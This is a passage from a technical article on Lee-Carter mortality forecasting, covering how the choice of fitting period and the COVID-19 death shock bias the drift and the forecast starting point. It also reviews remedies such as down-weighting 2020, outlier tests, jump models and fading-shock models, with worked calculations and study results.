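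That is doubtful, because a short fitting period makes the drift much less certain. For Swedish men and Canadian women the rule gave a fitting period of 1976 to 1985, which has only nine yearly changes, compared with 35 for a period starting in 1950. If the yearly shocks are equally large, the shorter period makes the standard deviation of the index 37 per cent larger 15 years ahead and 64 per cent larger 50 years ahead. Booth, Maindonald and Smith advised against forecasting further ahead than the length of the fitting period.

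The ranking of the methods can change at forecast horizons well short of 50 years. In the test by Shang and colleagues, the original Lee-Carter method was among the worst one year ahead, but its life expectancy forecasts performed well ten years ahead.

Some faults also take longer than 15 years to appear. The fanning out of death rates at different ages that Girosi and King described would add little to a model's errors in a backtest of that length. The 2006 comparison is therefore good evidence for preferring a recent fitting period in forecasts of 10 to 20 years for rich countries. For a 50-year forecast, it mainly shows that an accurate life expectancy can hide large errors in the underlying death rates.

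## Forecasting after the COVID-19 deaths

Forecasters who updated their models in 2021 had a pandemic in the last year of their data, whereas the backtests on data up to 2004 had none near a jump-off year. Richards (2024) writes in *Robust mortality forecasting in the presence of outliers* that such a shock biases the estimated parameters, distorts the starting point and inflates the variance. The formulas for the random walk with drift show how large each effect is.

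### A shock in the last fitted year

Suppose a pandemic raises the mortality index k by D in the jump-off year, the last of T fitted years, and mortality then returns to its old path. The drift is (k(T) − k(1))/(T − 1), so the shock makes it too high by D/(T − 1). The forecast h years ahead is the last value of the index plus h times the drift, and its error is

D + h × D/(T − 1) = D(1 + h/(T − 1))

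With 51 fitted years, the forecast 25 years ahead is too high by 1.5D. Shorter fitting periods make the error grow faster:

| Years ahead | 20 fitted years | 30 fitted years | 51 fitted years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05D | 1.03D | 1.02D |
| 10 | 1.53D | 1.34D | 1.20D |
| 25 | 2.32D | 1.86D | 1.50D |
| 50 | 3.63D | 2.72D | 2.00D |

Schnürch, Kleinow and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of mortality shocks on modelling and insurance valuation*, derive the same formula and convert it into death rates. If a pandemic raises the death rate at every age by 10 per cent, every log death rate rises by 0.095. Because the b(x) sum to 1, the index must rise by 0.095 times the number of age groups, which is 1.14 for 12 groups. At ages 60–64, where they set b(x) to 0.075, a forecast based on 30 years of data is 9.3 per cent too high after one year and 15.6 per cent after 20 years.

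They also fitted the Lee-Carter model to nine European countries for 1991–2020, once with the observed death rates for 2020 and once with the 2020 rates forecast by a model fitted to data up to 2019. Using the observed rates lowered the value of a 30-year annuity for a 65-year-old Polish man by 9 per cent and raised the value of a 30-year life insurance policy for a 35-year-old Italian man by 29 per cent. The changes were smallest in France, Germany and Sweden. When they fitted the model to death counts by maximum likelihood instead of using the SVD, the largest changes grew to 11 per cent for the annuity and 44 per cent for the life insurance.

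### A shock earlier in the data

The central forecast recovers once normal years follow the pandemic, because the drift depends only on the first and last values of the index. The same study tested this by assuming that death rates in 2021 returned to the level forecast before the pandemic. The central forecasts with and without the 2020 shock usually differed by at most 5 per cent.

The forecast intervals stayed wider because the estimated variance of the shocks was up to 6.7 times higher. For Spanish women, the interval for the value of an annuity was 2.6 times as wide. This problem will last for a long time, since a 30-year fitting period that ends in 2031 still contains 2020.

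The central forecast is wrong again if the shock year becomes the first year of the data. The drift is then too steep, and the forecast h years ahead is too low by hD/(T − 1). For a forecaster who always uses the latest 30 years, this will happen in 2049, when the data start in 2020, and the forecast 25 years ahead will be too low by 0.86D.

Death rates can also be unusually low in the year just after a pandemic, because some frail people who would have died that year have already died. *Bayesian model averaging for mortality forecasting using leave-future-out validation* describes such a scenario, in which the 2021 study adds two years of excess deaths and one year of slightly fewer deaths to French data for men. Starting a forecast from the year with fewer deaths makes D negative and the forecast death rates too low.

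### What each version does with the pandemic years

COVID-19 mainly killed old people, but b(x) is usually largest at young ages. The three-age example, with age responses of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, shows what happens. Suppose that in the last of 51 fitted years the death rate of the old is 10 per cent above its trend and the other two groups are on theirs. With 100,000 people in each group, the original method has to raise the index by 0.39 to match total deaths. The table shows by how many per cent the rates are too high if mortality returns to normal the next year:

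| Age group | Actual excess | Original method, jump-off year | Original method, 25 years ahead | Lee-Miller, jump-off year | Lee-Miller, 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0 | 22 | 34 | 0 | 10 |
| Middle | 0 | 12 | 19 | 0 | 6 |
| Old | 10 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 14 |

The original method spreads the pandemic to ages it did not affect. Lee and Miller's version starts from the observed rates, which keeps the young at their true level in the jump-off year, but it carries the full excess among the old into every later year. Both versions then add the error in the drift. (The table uses the same rise in the index for both. Lee and Miller match life expectancy, which would need a somewhat smaller rise, so their errors after 25 years would be a little lower.)

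Test results are consistent with the calculation for the original method. *Assessing the impact of the COVID-19 shock* (Robben, Antonio and Devriendt, 2021) found that a related model overestimated 2020 death rates at young ages and underestimated them at old ages. In *Simulating long-term impacts of mortality shocks* (2021), a Lee-Carter model did not capture a simulated shock that was larger at older ages, even when the model was fitted only to people over 65.

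The effects described here for the Booth-Maindonald-Smith version are derived from its formulas, not from a test. Its fitting period always ends in the last year of data, so it includes 2020 to 2022, which lie off the straight line whatever the starting year. The same misfit has a larger effect on a short period than on a long one, so using the ratio R would probably lead to longer periods than before the pandemic. If the period were still 20 years, the error 25 years ahead would be 2.3D.

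Hyndman and Ullah's robust weights might not detect a moderate pandemic, though this too comes from a calculation and has not been tested. In the earlier example with 100 single ages, the method dropped a year if its squared errors summed to more than 1.75, and an ordinary year's summed to 0.25. A 10 per cent rise in the death rate at every age adds 0.91, so the year stays in the data. A 15 per cent rise adds 1.95, so the method drops the year. If it drops the last year, the forecast continues from the year before, which assumes a full and immediate recovery.

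### Giving 2020 less weight

Robben and colleagues tested partial weights on Belgian data. They used Li and Lee's model, which has one Lee-Carter equation for the common trend of 13 European countries and a second for Belgium's deviation from it. They fitted the model to data from 1988–2020 and tried two ways of reducing the influence of 2020.

In one, they reduced the weight of 2020 when estimating the drift, but still started the forecast from the index for 2020. In the other, they followed Lee and Miller and started from observed rates, using a weighted average of the log death rates of 2019 and 2020. The table gives cohort life expectancy, which follows a generation through the death rates forecast for each year of its life:

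| Treatment of 2020 | Weight on 2020 | Years left, men aged 65 | Boys born in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast made before the pandemic | none | 20.38 | 89.91 |
| Weight in the drift | 0 | 19.69 | 89.28 |
| Weight in the drift | 1 | 19.43 | 88.05 |
| Weight in the jump-off rates | 0 | 20.30 | 89.91 |
| Weight in the jump-off rates | 0.5 | 19.50 | 88.22 |
| Weight in the jump-off rates | 1 | 19.10 | 87.07 |

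Giving 2020 full weight slowed the drift for men by 13 per cent, from −0.232 to −0.201 a year. Removing 2020 from the drift estimate recovered only about a quarter of the loss in forecast life expectancy for 65-year-olds, because the forecast still started from a pandemic year. It recovered two-thirds of the loss for newborns, because most of their deaths lie many decades ahead, where the drift matters more. Removing 2020 from the jump-off rates restored the earlier forecast almost completely for both groups.

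Choosing the weight requires a judgement about the future. A weight of 0 means assuming that death rates return to their 2019 level at once, and a weight of 1 means assuming that the whole excess is permanent. Robben and colleagues used five weights between 0 and 1 to show the range, and suggested that later research estimate the weight from data.

### Dummy variables and tests for outliers

The dummy variable that Lee and Carter used for 1918 also works for 2020, and again keeps the jump in the mortality index out of the drift. To remove the jump from the forecast's starting point too, the forecaster has to subtract the dummy's coefficient from the 2020 index.

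Richards fitted the Lee-Carter model to women aged 50 to 105 in England and Wales for 1971–2020 and used a statistical test to find outlier years in the index. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the test flagged ten of the 50 years, including 2020, but with a threshold of 3.5 it flagged only 2020. The choice of threshold affects the forecast intervals, because removing ten years cut the estimated standard deviation of the shocks by more than half. For men, the uncorrected forecast was nonsensical, while the corrected one had a sensible level and direction.

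The test can't show whether an outlier in the last year is a one-year jump, a permanent shift or a jump that fades away, because all three look the same until later data arrive. Anyone who forecast from 2020 data therefore had to assume how the pandemic would end, whichever method they used.

Richards also doubts that the model is right. In his data, 2020 was about five standard deviations from its expected value. If the shocks were normally distributed, a year that extreme should occur only a few times in a million years, yet the influenza years 1918 and 1919 were at least as bad as 2020 and 2021.

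### Letting the model produce shocks

Removing the pandemic years from the data also removes the evidence that pandemics happen. Schnürch, Kleinow and Wagner (2023), in *Accounting for COVID-19-type shocks in mortality modeling*, compared eight ways of treating the index, using men, women and both sexes together in nine European countries. A test rejected the assumption that the index's yearly changes are normally distributed in none of the 27 populations with data up to 2019, but in 12 of them when 2020 was included.

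Three of their models allow for two kinds of year:

- The peaks-over-threshold model uses a normal distribution for ordinary changes in the index and a separate distribution with a long upper tail for changes above a threshold.
- The jump model adds a shock that lasts one year and then disappears.
- The regime-switching model moves at random between a calm state and a state with larger shocks, and can stay in either for several years.

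They estimated the shocks from all available years, but used only the last 30 years to estimate the age responses, the drift and the size of ordinary shocks. In a backtest from 2010 to 2020, the models' central forecasts were almost equally accurate. Every model's 95 per cent intervals contained fewer than 95 per cent of the actual death rates. The peaks-over-threshold and regime-switching models came closest to 95 per cent at longer horizons, but the regime-switching intervals were sometimes too wide to be useful.

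The comparison also covered five hypothetical futures, from a quick return to normal to a lasting interruption of progress. Leaving out 2020 or using a dummy variable gave the largest errors in the worst of these. Schnürch and colleagues recommend the peaks-over-threshold model when future shocks matter, though this recommendation rests partly on futures they constructed themselves. The model also starts from the unmodified index for 2020, so its users need a separate correction for the jump-off error, such as averaging the last few values of the index.

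The jump model corrects the starting point by subtracting the expected size of the jump. For Poland, it estimated a 100 per cent probability of a jump in 2020 and removed most of the rise in the index. For Sweden, it estimated a probability of 28 per cent, and the starting point hardly changed.

### A separate age pattern, and shocks that fade

In those models a shock still moves all ages in proportion to b(x). Liu and Li added a separate age pattern for shocks in 2015, but their shocks last only one year. Goes, Barigou and Leucht (2025), in *Bayesian mortality modelling with pandemics*, let the shock fade:

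ln m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x)k(t) + c(x)J(t) + e(x,t)

J(t) = gJ(t−1) + N(t)Y(t)

Here c(x) is the age pattern of the shock and J(t) is its strength in year t. N(t) is 1 if a new shock occurs and 0 otherwise, Y(t) is the size of the new shock, and g is the share of a shock that remains a year later. If a pandemic raises the log death rate at age 80 by 0.16 and g is 0.5, the effect is 0.08 the next year and 0.04 the year after. If g is 0, the model reduces to Liu and Li's.

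Goes and colleagues fitted the model to COVID-19 data from the United States, Spain and Poland, and tested its forecasts on data from England and Wales that include the world wars. The model did better than Liu and Li's in both fit and forecasts. One age pattern cannot suit every shock, since about half of the deaths in the 1918 influenza were among people aged 20 to 40. Goes and colleagues estimate the parameters as probability distributions, so a future shock can have a different pattern from the last one.

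The pandemic's effect on mortality also fades at different speeds for different causes of death. Liu and Zhou (2026), in *The Long Shadow of Pandemic*, divided American deaths for 1968–2023 into six groups of causes. Among men, mortality from the group containing COVID-19 peaked in 2021 and then fell sharply. Mortality from circulatory diseases and from external causes, such as accidents and overdoses, peaked in 2021 or 2022 and declined more slowly. Cancer mortality hardly changed.

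Their model multiplies the initial jump by a factor that depends on the cause and on the number of years since the shock, s:

factor = γ × β^α × s^(α−1) × exp(−βs)

The parameter γ sets the size of the later effect, α sets when it peaks and β sets how fast it fades. With γ = 3, α = 2 and β = 1, the effect is 1.10 times the initial jump after one year, 0.81 after two and 0.45 after three. The effect on a cause with these values would peak in 2021, while the effect on a cause with a small γ would disappear almost at once. Liu and Zhou estimated the three parameters for each cause from only three years of data after the initial jump, 2021 to 2023, so their estimates of how fast the effects fade are uncertain.

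### What actuaries do now

According to Richards, most actuaries at first kept using models fitted to data up to 2019. The Continuous Mortality Investigation, the research body of British actuaries, gave 2020 data no weight and data from every other year full weight in the standard version of its 2020 model. The Royal Dutch Actuarial Association kept its 2020 forecast but tested how much it would change if the data included estimated pandemic deaths.

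By 2022, Daneel and colleagues were giving both 2020 and 2021 a weight of 0, and in 2023 they gave fractional weights to the years after the pandemic. Richards objects that people choose these weights by hand, and that a weight does not measure the size of the shock, so it can't supply a clean starting point. The Belgian results support his objection about the starting point. Insurers under European rules also have trouble with hand-picked weights, because they have to refit their models to many simulated futures and can't choose new weights for each one.

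Van Berkum and colleagues add a third layer to Li and Lee's model to account for the pandemic. They estimate this layer from weekly deaths, but choose how quickly the excess deaths fade instead of estimating it. *Periodic evaluation of defined-contribution pension fund* (2025) uses a Lee-Carter model with temporary jumps to project the death rates of a fund's members.

### Had death rates returned to their trend?

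The answer depends on which earlier trend the forecaster continues. The table extends the official figures for life expectancy at birth from 2019 at a recent and a long-run pace:

| Country and latest year | 2019 | Latest | Expected at the recent pace | Expected at the long-run pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 78.9 (2010–2019) | 79.4 (1989–2019) |
| Australia, 2023 | about 83.2 | 83.0 | 83.8 (2012–2019) | 84.0 (1999–2019) |

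In 2024, life expectancy in the United States was slightly above the nearly flat trend of the 2010s but about 0.4 years below the longer-term trend. Australia's was 0.8 to 1.0 years below both of its trends, although its figure is an average of 2022 to 2024 and so includes the many deaths of 2022.

In France, the recovery also differed between ages. *A penalized distributed lag non-linear Lee-Carter framework for regional weekly mortality forecasting* (2025) fits a model to weekly deaths for 1990–2019 and forecasts 2020–2024 using the actual temperatures and influenza activity. In the three regions shown, the death rates of women aged 70 to 74 were still outside the 95 per cent forecast interval after 2022. *Granular mortality modeling with temperature and epidemic shocks* (2025) uses French data up to mid-2022 and a model that switches between three states. The model captured the excess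 deaths among people over 90 in the following winter, so part of the excess came from shocks that a model can allow for.

Death rates fell in the United States and Australia in 2025, which probably narrowed the gaps. A forecast that starts from 2025 therefore has a much smaller jump-off error than one that starts from 2020 or 2021. Its intervals will still be too wide for ordinary years unless the forecaster treats the pandemic years separately.
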